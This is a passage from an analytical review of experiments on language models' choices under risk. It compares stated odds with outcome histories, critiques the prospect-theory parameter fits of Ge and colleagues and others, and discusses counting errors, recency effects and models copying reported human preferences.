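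The highest bet on the more common colour always maximises the expected score, so the reasoning models again came close to maximising expected value, as the commercial models did in Ge and colleagues' experiment. But this strategy is dangerous, because with six boxes of one colour and four of the other, betting 95% of the score raises it by 19% on average but has a 40% chance of cutting it to a twentieth.

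Comparing the two games can't measure a description-experience gap, because they differ in their payoffs and in the decision, as well as in whether the player sees the odds. The Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task are more alike, since in both the player decides how far to pursue a reward as the risk of losing it grows.

In the card task, the player turns over some of 32 cards, knowing how many of them are loss cards. Suppose one loss card subtracts 250 points and ends the round, every other card adds 30 points, and the player keeps points already won. A risk-neutral player should then turn 23 cards. In the balloon task, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses that money. The player can't calculate when to stop without some idea of when balloons burst, which people get by playing many of them.

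In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) gave both tasks to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to choose the number of cards or pumps in advance and got no feedback, so the balloon task tested decisions under unknown odds but not learning.

Kocielnik and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity along directions derived from each model's choices in one of the tasks. This strongly affected risk-taking in that task, but only 7% of the effect carried over to the other. Risk-taking may therefore depend on different internal features when the odds are visible than when they are hidden. But the tasks also differed in their wording and required answers, which could partly explain why so little of the effect carried over.

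Players can also know the payoffs and have to learn only the risk. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had players choose among nine locations with known rewards. Locations with higher rewards also had a higher, unstated risk of attack. Over the second half of 120 solo rounds, agents running Llama-3.3-70B chose safer locations than people did (4.3 against 4.9 on average) but earned about as much. The agents' fitted learning rate was 0.71, compared with 0.53 for people, though rates varied widely within both groups. If the updating works as in the slot-machine formula, the last two outcomes made up 92% of the agents' estimate and 78% of people's. The study had no version in which players were told the risk, so the agents' extra caution could come from how they learned or from their attitude to risk.

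### Newer models and different kinds of memory

Horowitz and Plonsky tested two models from 2024, neither of which was a reasoning model. No one seems to have published a repeat of their four tasks with models from 2026, so the last-outcome rule may not describe current systems. Okada and colleagues also used a model that is now old, Llama-3.3-70B.

Recent work suggests that the software around a model also matters. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, turned 25 psychological tasks, including the balloon task, into environments where an agent's actions determine what it sees next. They trained a neural network on human choices in each task and used it to score how likely a person would be to make the agent's choices. Each agent had one of five memory designs, ranging from no record to a complete record. Memory raised the scores mainly by making choices more predictable rather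 than more human-like.

One design gave the agent only its six most recent rounds. This memory limit could create an apparent bias that an analyst might wrongly attribute to the model. In Horowitz and Plonsky's rare-loss task, six consecutive rounds contain no loss 53% of the time. An agent that averaged those rounds perfectly would gamble whenever they contained no loss, and would therefore gamble more often than an agent with the complete record.

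### What playing adds to a written record

With partial feedback, players have to explore, and those who stop too early can seem to neglect a rare gain or dislike risk. Someone who tries the rare-gain gamble once and then always takes the option with the better average has a 90% chance of abandoning the gamble permanently. Full feedback rules this out, as does a written history with equally long lists for both options.

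A player's record also contains its own past choices, which can influence a language model even when there is nothing to learn from them. In an experiment in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models made ten decisions in a row and were asked to choose each of two actions with a given probability. With a 50% target, Gemma 4 picked one of the actions 74% of the time when it couldn't see its earlier choices and 50% when it could. But Gemma 4 and four other models reached the target by alternating, switching actions between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

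Seeing its past choices can also make a model more likely to repeat them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models became more likely to reissue a failed software command once the command and its error message were in the transcript. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command's text, regardless of what the message reported. The study did not use gambles, but in a gambling task the same tendency could look like a preference for a losing option. Similarly, a model that tends to alternate between options could appear to be reacting to surprises.

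Players who make different early choices can also end up with different histories. To compare a model with people, researchers often show it a person's recorded history and ask for the next choice. Cao and colleagues point out that this returns the model to the person's history after every round, so it never faces the results of its own unusual choices. It may also have to continue from choices it would almost never have made.

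The order of payoffs matters in a written list too, but an experimenter can shuffle the list. A model that calculates averages should give the same answer after the shuffle, while one that relies on the last few entries may not. Shuffling is harder to interpret in live play because each payoff may have influenced later choices.

Any of these influences, along with sampling error and risk attitude, can therefore make a model choose differently when it learns from feedback than when it is given the odds. To separate them, an experimenter could let a model play, then give fresh copies of it the same payoffs in four forms: the full record with its choices, the payoffs without the choices, the payoffs in random order, and the observed frequencies as stated odds. Comparing the copies' choices would show the effects of past choices, of order, and of having to count. Klingebiel and Zhu ran part of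 this comparison on people, but no one seems to have published all of it for language models.

It would also help to ask the model for its estimates before it chooses. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, did this with six models and 100 people in navigation, medical and investment tasks. They compared decisions made at the same level of reported risk, so that a model that misjudged a danger would not automatically count as bold. In repeated gambles, however, asking may change the model's choices. Hayes and colleagues removed a bias just by asking for an estimate first, so experiments would also need runs without the question.

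## Risk and loss parameters fitted to model choices

Researchers often fit the prospect-theory formulas to a model's choices, which summarizes the choices in a few numbers such as curvature and loss aversion. In the published comparisons, very different numbers often describe the same choices, so a change in one number between stated odds and outcome histories does not necessarily mean that the model's risk attitude has changed.

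### Fitted values in the two formats

Ge and colleagues fitted four parameters to each chooser in each format. They kept the curvature σ and the probability weighting γ but used separate decisiveness parameters for questions about gains (β-gain) and losses (β-loss). They searched between 0.01 and 1,000 for the values that minimised the average squared difference between predicted and observed choice rates.

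| Chooser | Format | σ | γ | β-gain | β-loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Stated odds | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.1 | Histories | 1.01 | 0.99 | 460 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stated odds | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| GPT-4.1 | Histories | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 39 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stated odds | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 | 0.015 |
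| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Histories | 1.57 | 0.82 | 2.61 | 14 | 0.047 |
| People | Stated odds | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| People | Histories | 0.98 | 0.92 | 7 | 7 | 0.022 |

The fitted σ values do not support the usual conclusions about these three models' risk attitudes. For gains, a σ below 1 normally indicates risk aversion and a σ above 1 indicates risk seeking. That would make GPT-5.1 mildly risk-averse with stated odds and risk-neutral with histories, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would be risk-averse with stated odds and strongly risk-seeking with histories.

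### Why GPT-5.1's estimate lies outside its own interval

When the odds were stated, GPT-5.1's choices were almost perfectly consistent and followed expected value. These choices provide little information about the curvature parameter σ because there were only three pairs of gambles. If a chooser weights probabilities correctly, any σ between 0.73 and 1.24 predicts the same choice in every pair, for gains and losses alike. A risk-averse chooser with a σ of 0.75, who values a 50% chance of $100 at about $40, would therefore give the same answers in this part of the experiment as a risk-seeking chooser with a σ of 1.2, who values it at about $56.

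Allowing for probability weighting widens the range further. The next table shows how often three choosers would pick the option with the higher expected value when β is 1,000. It assumes the largest payoff in each pair counts as 1, because GPT-5.1's fitted values would otherwise predict near-random choices for the smaller payoffs.

| σ | γ | $100 or $96 | $5,000 or $3,500 | $7 or $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
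| 0.87 | 0.81 | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.33 | 1.16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top row gives the published estimates for GPT-5.1, and the middle row gives the values for an exactly risk-neutral chooser. The bottom row gives the values Ge and colleagues obtained for GPT-5.1 when they fitted a more standard version of prospect theory.

The published 95% interval for GPT-5.1's curvature runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate of 0.87. To calculate the interval, Ge and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets from the fitted model, refitted each one and took the middle 95% of the results. Such an interval should normally contain the estimate. The search probably settled on one well-fitting combination of parameter values for the real data and another for the simulated data. The narrow interval describes the second combination and doesn't reflect how many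 others would fit.

The intervals for decisiveness have a related problem. GPT-5.1's interval for β-loss runs from 1,000 to 1,000, which excludes the estimate of 802. Changing β hardly alters the fit once the predicted choice rates are close to 0 or 100%, so a zero-width interval doesn't mean the estimate is precise.

Histories provide more information about curvature because their lists contain many different frequencies. GPT-5.1's interval from histories is 0.99 to 1.03. The rise in its estimate from 0.87 to 1.01 is not evidence that its attitude to risk changed, since a risk-neutral model would fit well in both formats.

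Olmo-3-7B-Think, one of the small open-weight reasoning models, is a better candidate for a real change. With stated odds, its fitted values are 1.33 for σ and 1.16 for γ, which again match expected value. With histories, they are 0.73 and 0.71, and the fit is nearly perfect. These lower values imply that the model prefers a sure $3,500 to an 80% chance of $5,000, so its choices do differ between the formats. But the model may have undercounted the wins, and the fitted γ can't distinguish that from underweighting large probabilities.

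### Curvature and decisiveness in the conversational models

GPT-4.1's curvature (σ) of 1.53 with histories comes from the loss questions alone. Its β-gain is at the lower limit of 0.01, so the formula predicts an even split on every gain question, whatever the curvature. For losses, a σ above 1 means that large losses count disproportionately, which makes a sure loss more attractive than a gamble with the same expected value. If the estimate describes an attitude at all, it is caution about large losses rather than a taste for risk. Much the same applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose choices with histories were far more decisive for losses than for gains.

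A β near zero also doesn't prove that a model answers at random. A model that always picks the first option listed would get the same result, because the formula has no term for order and the best fit across both orders is an even split. Option order strongly affected the conversational models, so it may partly explain their low β values.

With outcome histories, GPT-4.1's interval of 1.44 to 1.59 is narrow even though the formula fits its choices poorly. The interval comes from simulations run as if the fitted formula were correct, so it leaves out any error in the formula itself.

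### Why loss-only choices can't measure loss aversion

None of Ge and colleagues' gambles mixes gains and losses. Suppose option A loses an amount a with probability p, and option B loses b with probability q. In standard prospect theory, their values are

U(A) = −λ × w(p) × a^σ and U(B) = −λ × w(q) × b^σ.

Both contain λ, so it can move outside the difference in the choice rule:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βλ(w(q)b^σ − w(p)a^σ))).

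When every option is a loss, choices depend only on the product βλ. A chooser with λ = 2 and β = 5 behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and β = 10 in these choices, so we cannot estimate loss aversion (λ) from them alone, however many we collect.

Adding gain-only choices determines β and so gives λ a definite value. But λ is then the ratio of decisiveness about losses to decisiveness about gains, which is not the same as loss aversion. Ge and colleagues use β-loss divided by β-gain as a proxy for loss aversion. A model that often misses minus signs would have a low ratio without giving losses less weight, and a model that reads losses more accurately than gains would have a high one.

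The standard version of prospect theory, with λ and a single β, therefore makes the same predictions as the version with two β values, apart from the limits on the parameter search. The published fits confirm this in several cases. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct reading histories, the version with two β values has a β-gain of 4.80 and a β-loss of 1.29. The standard version also has a β of 4.80, and multiplying it by its λ of 0.27 gives 1.30, nearly the same as β-loss.

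Some of the λ values from the standard version are absurd as measures of loss aversion. GPT-5.1 has a λ of 1,000 in both formats, the highest value the search allowed. GPT-4.1 has a λ of 0.01 with stated odds and 3.42 with histories, which would mean it ignores losses in one format and is more loss-averse than most people in the other.

### How human curvature can be 0.87 or 0.04

When the odds are stated, the curvature fitted to people's choices is 0.87 in the version with two β values and 0.04 in the standard version. Both versions have a mean squared error of 0.004, but the first version's predictions correlate somewhat better with people's choices (0.79 versus 0.67).

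The other parameters offset the difference. In the standard version, γ is 0.13, so an 80% chance gets a weight of only about 0.01, and β is 0.49. For the choice between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a sure $3,500, the first set of parameters predicts that 36% of people will gamble and the second predicts 38%. Taken literally, though, the second set implies that the gamble is worth far less than a cent to these people.

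Ge and colleagues suggest that the standard version distorted the curvature because λ and β are hard to separate in loss choices. Since the two versions can make almost the same predictions, the search may simply have stopped at different solutions. But in the loss version of that pair, the published standard parameters (with λ at 66) predict that almost everyone will gamble, while the other set predicts an even split, so it is hard to see how both could have such a small error on the same answers.

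Fixing one parameter in advance can produce even stranger estimates. When Ge and colleagues held β at 1, they estimated GPT-5.1's curvature at 338 for gambles with stated odds.

People's curvature with stated odds is poorly known. In the version with two β values, its interval runs from 0.32 to 3.59, which covers both strong risk aversion and extreme risk seeking. This data set therefore can't support a claim that a model has "human-like" curvature, or that outcome histories changed people's curvature.

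### Loss aversion in mixed gambles

To measure loss aversion, the experimenter has to offer gambles with both a possible gain and a possible loss. Suppose a model can accept an even chance of winning G or losing L, or decline and get nothing. If the same exponent α applies to gains and losses, the model should accept when G^α is greater than λ × L^α. The experimenter can estimate the loss-aversion coefficient λ from the model's choices because λ multiplies only one side.

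In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models gambles of this kind and others that involved only gains or only losses. The amounts ranged from £0.20 to £12. They ran each model 30 times, with 90 choices per run, and estimated λ from the 30 mixed gambles in each run.

The table gives their estimates, with separate exponents for gains and losses. The last column shows the gain that would make the model indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with an even chance of winning that amount or losing £10, assuming the formula uses amounts in pounds.

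| Model | λ | Gain exponent | Loss exponent | Gain needed to offset £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.23 | £4.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.22 | £11.00 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.50 | £10.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 0.34 | 0.34 | £11.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 0.39 | 0.38 | £11.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 0.65 | 0.63 | £10.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.89 | £10.20 |
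| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.91 | £10.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 0.44 | 0.31 | £14.00 |

Most of these models give losses about the same weight as equal gains. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study accepted a gamble only when the possible gain was about twice the possible loss, although researchers disagree about how loss-averse people are on average.

The values at both ends of the table are the least reliable. Llama 4 Maverick took only 32% of the gambles with the higher expected value and 23% of those with the lower. Every version of the formula based on money predicted the model's choices less accurately than its overall gambling rate did. GPT-4o mini accepted 54% of the gambles with the lower expected value, so its λ of 0.88 may reflect indiscriminate gambling more than a low weight on losses.

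The last column also shows why λ shouldn't be compared without the exponents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a higher λ than Kimi K2.5 (1.19 against 1.05), but the gain that offsets a £10 loss is smaller for Claude. For a £1 loss the order reverses, and the offsetting gain is £1.20 for Claude and £1.12 for Kimi.

### When a tie looks like loss aversion

A λ slightly above 1 may reflect only a tendency to choose the sure option when it has the same expected value as the gamble. In those cases, most of the models gambled 11% to 38% of the time.

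A second experiment by Marks and Vollberg shows how strongly such a habit can affect the estimate. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 chose whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall by given percentages. Three of the six combinations of model and presentation produced identical choices. In these, the models bought whenever the possible gain exceeded the possible loss and declined otherwise, including in the 184 of 1,350 choices where the two were equal. The fitted λ was 1.106, with an interval from 1.101 to 1.115.

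Marks and Vollberg marked this estimate of loss aversion as unidentifiable because any λ slightly above 1 would lead to the same choices, even though the estimate is highly significant by the usual standards. They did this whenever a fitted formula predicted at least 98% of the choices correctly. The same rule would probably have excluded GPT-5.1's curvature estimate in Ge and colleagues' experiment.

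### Feelings about gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each result would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They wanted to find out whether a model has a stable way of valuing money that also guides its choices. The ratings are self-reports and don't show that a model feels anything.

GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 gave these ratings in three ways. In the separate version, each amount had its own prompt. In the sequential version, the model could see its earlier ratings. In the joint version, it rated all the amounts together in one list. The curves fitted to Kimi K2.5's ratings of pounds won or lost give these values:

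| Presentation | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £1 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 18 | 29 | −15 | −23 |
| Sequential | 11 | 40 | −13 | −42 |
| Joint | 5 | 42 | −6 | −44 |

When Kimi K2.5 rated the amounts separately, it rated winning £10 as only 1.6 times as good as winning £1. When it rated them together, the ratio was about 9. Ratings were stronger for gains than for losses in the separate version, and stronger for losses in the joint version. The sequential version showed no statistically significant difference in scale between the two.

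Eight of the nine models clearly gave gains a larger scale than losses when they rated amounts separately. Gemini 3 Flash gave large gains nearly the maximum rating but large losses only about −25. If the same valuation had guided its choices, it should have accepted many losing gambles, but it didn't. This mismatch doesn't prove that ratings and choices come from different valuations, because a choice always offers something to compare and a separate rating doesn't.

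The joint ratings may be straighter only because GPT-5 nano repeated the amount as its rating in 25 of 30 runs, such as +12 for winning £12. The sequential version is better evidence because the model still gave one rating at a time. Its curves straightened only partly.

A model's ratings didn't reliably help predict its choices. For Kimi K2.5, when it could see its earlier answers, the ratings predicted choices better than a single money-based formula did, but not better than money-based formulas fitted to each run separately. Asking a model how a loss would feel is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether it accepts the gamble.

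### Thinking models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found little loss aversion in a model that reasons before answering. It tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with step-by-step thinking switched on. The model's choices between a sure amount and a gamble changed sharply at the point where the expected values were equal. Its fitted curvature exponent was about 1, and its weighting of stated probabilities was close to linear. The two OpenAI reasoning models that Marks and Vollberg tested, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2, had similarly weak loss aversion, but their exponents were well below 1.

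Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, although Tak and colleagues had tried to word the prompt neutrally. The same dislike of unknown odds could make a model avoid the risky option in an outcome history, and an analyst who fitted only σ and γ would attribute that avoidance to curvature or weighting.

Tak and colleagues also told the model to act as if it were afraid. It then rejected every mixed gamble, so the data could not determine λ. To plot a line anyway, they set its slope 5% above the highest ratio of gain to loss that the model had rejected. That slope depends on which gambles they offered. If they had included more generous ones and the model had rejected those too, it would have looked even more loss-averse.

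None of these studies presented mixed gambles as outcome histories. Whether the format changes a model's loss aversion is therefore still unknown.

### Estimates from the GPT-4 era

Two studies from 2024 disagreed about how human-like models were at the time. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked models to compare gambles with lists of sure amounts, much as Tversky and Kahneman had done with students. A model qualified only if at least 80% of its answers were consistent, meaning it didn't reject a sure amount after accepting a worse one. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo qualified. Both were less loss-averse than people and weighted the probabilities of gains almost correctly, though GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do.

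*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found risk aversion and loss aversion in GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-4 Turbo was the most risk-averse of the three, whereas Ross and colleagues had found it less risk-averse than people are about gains.

The methods could explain some of the disagreement. Ross and colleagues printed each gamble's expected value in the prompt, which made it easy for a model to choose by that value. Jia and colleagues recorded where a model switched from one gamble to another in a series of choices. They used these switches to find ranges for curvature and probability weighting, then used those ranges to calculate one for λ, the loss aversion parameter, so any error in the first two estimates carried over into the third. The models may also have been repeating findings about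 people from their training text. These estimates describe old models and shouldn't be used to predict how current ones will choose.

### Whether prospect theory fits at all

By 2025 some researchers doubted that the formulas suited language models. *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, a paper by Wang and colleagues from that year, argues that model decisions become unstable under epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Ge and colleagues built their framework on this paper.

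Ge and colleagues' own results support part of this criticism. When the models saw outcome histories, the formula's predictions correlated at only 0.45 to 0.58 with the choices of the commercial conversational models, compared with at least 0.94 for the commercial reasoning models. But a good fit to a reasoning model is weak support for prospect theory. With σ, γ and λ all equal to 1, the formula also describes an expected-value maximiser, which has none of the tendencies that Kahneman and Tversky introduced the formula to explain.

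The fit was also poor for people reading histories, with a correlation of just 0.53. An alternative formula based on regret, which compares each payoff with what the other option would have paid, generally fit both models and people worse.

For the conversational models, part of the misfit may come from the order of the options, which the formula ignores. GPT-4.1's squared error when given outcome histories was 0.106, the error that would result if order alone moved its choice rates 33 percentage points above and below the predicted rates. Adding a position term to the formula would show how much of the misfit remains.

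## Evidence on why the format changes model choices

At least four factors could lead a language model to choose differently after reading a list of payoffs than after reading the odds. These explanations make different predictions, so experiments can test them.

The model may apply a formula correctly to stated odds but fail to count or average a list of outcomes. If so, its errors should grow with the length of the list and disappear when the experimenter supplies the counts.

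A model reading a list of payoffs may give too much weight to the last few, or to a striking one such as a rare 7 among zeros. If it relies mostly on recent payoffs, shuffling the list should change its choice, while the length of the list should matter little. Horowitz and Plonsky found last-outcome behaviour in feedback learning, which makes this reliance on recent payoffs plausible.

The wording may lead the model to reproduce patterns of human choice from its training text. If so, the model's choices should resemble those of people who see the same format, and should change with the wording even when the numbers stay the same.

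Finally, the gap may come from sampling error. If so, it should shrink with longer lists and vanish if the experimenter matches the stated odds to the frequencies in the list.

### Histories of 20 and 100 payoffs

In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, the commercial conversational models followed expected value most closely when given stated odds, less closely when given histories of 100 payoffs, and least closely when given histories of 20. The commercial reasoning models changed much less across these formats.

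This is evidence against the simplest counting explanation, in which more payoffs lead to more mistakes. Sampling error would produce the same pattern, but only if the expected-value maximiser used the true odds, which seems unlikely.

A model can also score better on longer histories without counting any better. Suppose it always takes the $5,000 gamble over the sure $3,500, whatever the history contains. The gamble has the higher average in 80% of 20-payoff histories and 99% of 100-payoff histories, so the model would pick the option with the higher average more often in the longer ones.

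Each pair had only four lists of each length, so if every model read the same lists, a few unusual short ones could also have lowered all the conversational models' scores.

Ge and colleagues use the result to argue against a memory limit. DeepSeek-Chat's context window holds 128,000 tokens, and two lists of 100 payoffs take up less than 1% of it. A model running out of space should also do worse with longer lists, not better. This is a good argument that the model has every payoff available, but not that it combines them correctly.

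The comparison provides little evidence about the influence of recent payoffs. Someone who looked only at the last payoff in each list, and tossed a coin when they were equal, would pick the truly better option in 63% of histories of either length, averaged over the three pairs. Someone who averaged each list perfectly would pick it in 66% of the short histories and 72% of the long ones. An analyst who uses only the true odds can therefore barely distinguish the two strategies with these gambles.

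### How well models count

Models that answer immediately can count a few items reliably, but their accuracy may fall quickly as the number grows. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count up to 20 records scattered through a long text. In most of their 12 comparisons, the same model answered both immediately and after reasoning in writing.

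When models counted records in texts of about 1,000 tokens and answered immediately, their median accuracy was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across all counts and texts of up to 20,000 tokens. These texts fitted easily into the models' context windows, so a long window doesn't guarantee a correct count.

Internal activity in two of the models suggests a reason. When the models answered immediately, they drew on all the records at once, and their representations of neighbouring counts overlapped. When they reasoned first, they went through the records one at a time and kept a running count.

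Each step can still fail. If every step independently has a 1% chance of error, a count of 20 is correct 82% of the time and a count of 80 only 45% of the time.

But a wrong count doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. The next table shows the smallest miscount that would reverse an expected-value maximiser's choice, assuming the lists match the stated odds as closely as possible.

| Pair | 20 payoffs per option | 100 payoffs per option |
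|---|---|---|
| $5,000 or a sure $3,500 | 3 wins too few, out of 16 | 11 wins too few, out of 80 |
| $7 or $4 | 1 win, for either option | 2 extra wins of $7, or 3 missed wins of $4 |
| $100 or $96 | 1 win, for either option | 1 win, for either option |

A model could therefore count rather badly and still choose correctly between the $5,000 gamble and the sure amount. It could also count the 4 zeros instead of the 16 wins, which should be easier. With the $100 and $96 pair, however, any miscount could lead to the wrong choice.

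Clean lists seem to be much easier for models than records embedded in prose. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the items in lists of up to 20 letters or words, after giving them three examples. All but the smallest models were right at least 94% of the time without any written reasoning. But the models had to count every item in those lists, whereas a reader of an outcome history has to count one payoff and skip the others.

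The same models were poor at finding items by their position from the end of a list. With 20-item lists, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 84% of questions about positions counted from the start, but only 16% of those about positions counted from the end. Asking a model which payoffs came last would therefore be a poor test of whether those payoffs influenced its choice. The experimenter has to move the payoffs and see whether the choice changes.

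Accuracy can also depend on what the items are. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, gave four models lists of cities, chemicals, phone numbers and other items, with no duplicates and nothing to skip. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was about 41 percentage points more accurate on the easiest kind of item than on the hardest. More reasoning effort did not noticeably improve its overall accuracy.

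Three of the four models were better at marking each item than at giving the total, so part of the problem seems to be adding up items a model has already recognised. A model might similarly count payoffs of "5000" and "−5000" differently, which would look like a difference in its attitude to gains and losses.

Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test of the format itself in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*. They gave models a sample either as a table of frequencies or as a list of every observation, then asked about the probabilities. Models given the list had to count before they could answer, and the study reports performance losses of more than 60% as the list grew.

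The larger models were very accurate when given frequencies. GPT-4.1-mini identified the most common of 54 possible outcomes 96% of the time. This directly supports the counting explanation, but the models were older and the samples had many more possible outcomes than a gamble that pays either one amount or nothing. The models also didn't choose between gambles, so we can't tell whether their errors would have changed a choice.

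### Explanations that come after the choice

If counting is the problem, writing out the calculation should help. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, most models came closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for a letter alone, but Claude-Haiku-4.5 followed expected value best with no explanation. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved models further from expected value again.

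Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly changed their choices, and Gemini-2.5-Pro behaved like the conversational models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed their choices only when the prompt asked for mathematics.

These results are hard to use as a test of counting because the prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation. A model that follows this order writes the letter of its choice first, so the explanation can't affect the choice. The explanation may justify a choice made without any calculation.

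The request can still change the choice, since the model reads it before answering. Some models may also have ignored the order and calculated before choosing. Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models respond to a request for mathematics with more words but no better reasoning, though they acknowledge that they did not compare explanations before and after the choice. They also don't report the effect separately for stated odds and histories. If the counting explanation is right, the effect should be larger for histories.

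A better test would have the model count the payoffs before answering with a letter. Shan and colleagues found that when models with their reasoning mode switched off were told to list the records, they showed much of the same internal process as models that reasoned by default. A conversational model may therefore be able to count the payoffs in a history if the prompt lets it do so before answering.

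### Reasoning and conversational versions

Another test uses three pairs of open-weight models from the experiment by Ge and colleagues. The table shows the fitted values of β, the decisiveness parameter, for each pair.

| Model | Stated odds: gains | Stated odds: losses | Histories: gains | Histories: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 403 | 7 | 0.82 |
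| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 121 | 4.80 | 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |

When the odds were stated, every reasoning version was much more decisive than its conversational counterpart. Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed expected value closely in that format but became far less decisive when given outcome histories. Its fitted values imply that it would take the $5,000 gamble only about 40% of the time after a history with exactly 80% wins.

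We would expect this pattern from a model that has learned the formula but can't reliably extract the numbers from a list. The fit was poor, though, so the 40% figure is only a rough indication.

Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups of models. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that training, because two released versions of a model may also differ in their training examples, later stages of training and how much they write before answering. Shan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model and showed that the last difference alone can be very large.

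The Olmo pair is an especially clear example. Developers usually train such models in stages, and Ge and colleagues tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a program can check.

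Fine-tuning of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct began from the fine-tuned checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Think, so the conversational model had already received the first stage of reasoning training. With stated odds, the Think checkpoint was highly consistent, with β at 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. After conversational fine-tuning, β fell to 309 for gains and 130 for losses. The model may have kept its mathematical ability but learned to answer without using it.

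Ge and colleagues found that the two later stages had no systematic effect and suggest that the first stage may be the main source of the difference. The results with stated odds support this, since the Think models hardly changed after fine-tuning.

With outcome histories, however, the smaller Think model's choices correlated more strongly with the prospect-theory formula's predictions as training progressed. The correlation was 0.61 after fine-tuning, 0.96 after preference optimisation and 1.00 in the finished model. The 32-billion-parameter version showed no such rise, with correlations of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.93 at the same stages.

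More predictable choices were not necessarily better. The smaller model's fitted values imply that it would take the $5,000 gamble after preference optimisation, but the sure $3,500 after reinforcement learning. The finished model's confidence intervals are wide, so this reversal may not be real.

To find out what mathematical training does, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same amount of data, with and without mathematics, and then test both versions with the same limit on written reasoning.

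### Copying reported human choices

A model might also give the answers it has read that people give. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested a version of this explanation in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, running GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B in 100 separate sessions each per condition.

In two studies, the models read about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. One prompt reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests a liking for Tenits. Another reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which the larger amount alone could explain. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly in both cases. The effect weakened when following people's apparent preference would cost the model more money.

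Another study described to a model a fictitious experiment on 50-50 bets, each offering a $6 gain or a loss of $2 to $7. In one version, the participants were loss-averse. In the other, most accepted every bet except the one with a $7 loss. The model then chose which of the same bets to take.

GPT-4o's average loss-aversion parameter, λ, was about 1.24 after the loss-averse report and 1.07 after the other report. Qwen's averages were 1.74 and about 0.93, respectively. The stated number of participants in the experiment, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

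In the last study, the models read abstracts of the three meta-analyses of human loss aversion, whose estimates of λ range from 1.07 to 1.96. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract with the highest estimate and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. Qwen's values were 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its values were closer together, at 1.52 and 1.08.

GPT-4o's λ of 1.09 without any paper, which Yechiam and Tarabeih describe as a very minor bias, could come entirely from declining a bet with equal gain and loss. They calculated λ by dividing the $6 gain by the largest loss the model accepted and by the smallest it rejected, then averaging the two results. An expected-value maximiser that declines such a bet gets (6/5 + 6/6)/2 = 1.10, while one that accepts it gets 0.93.

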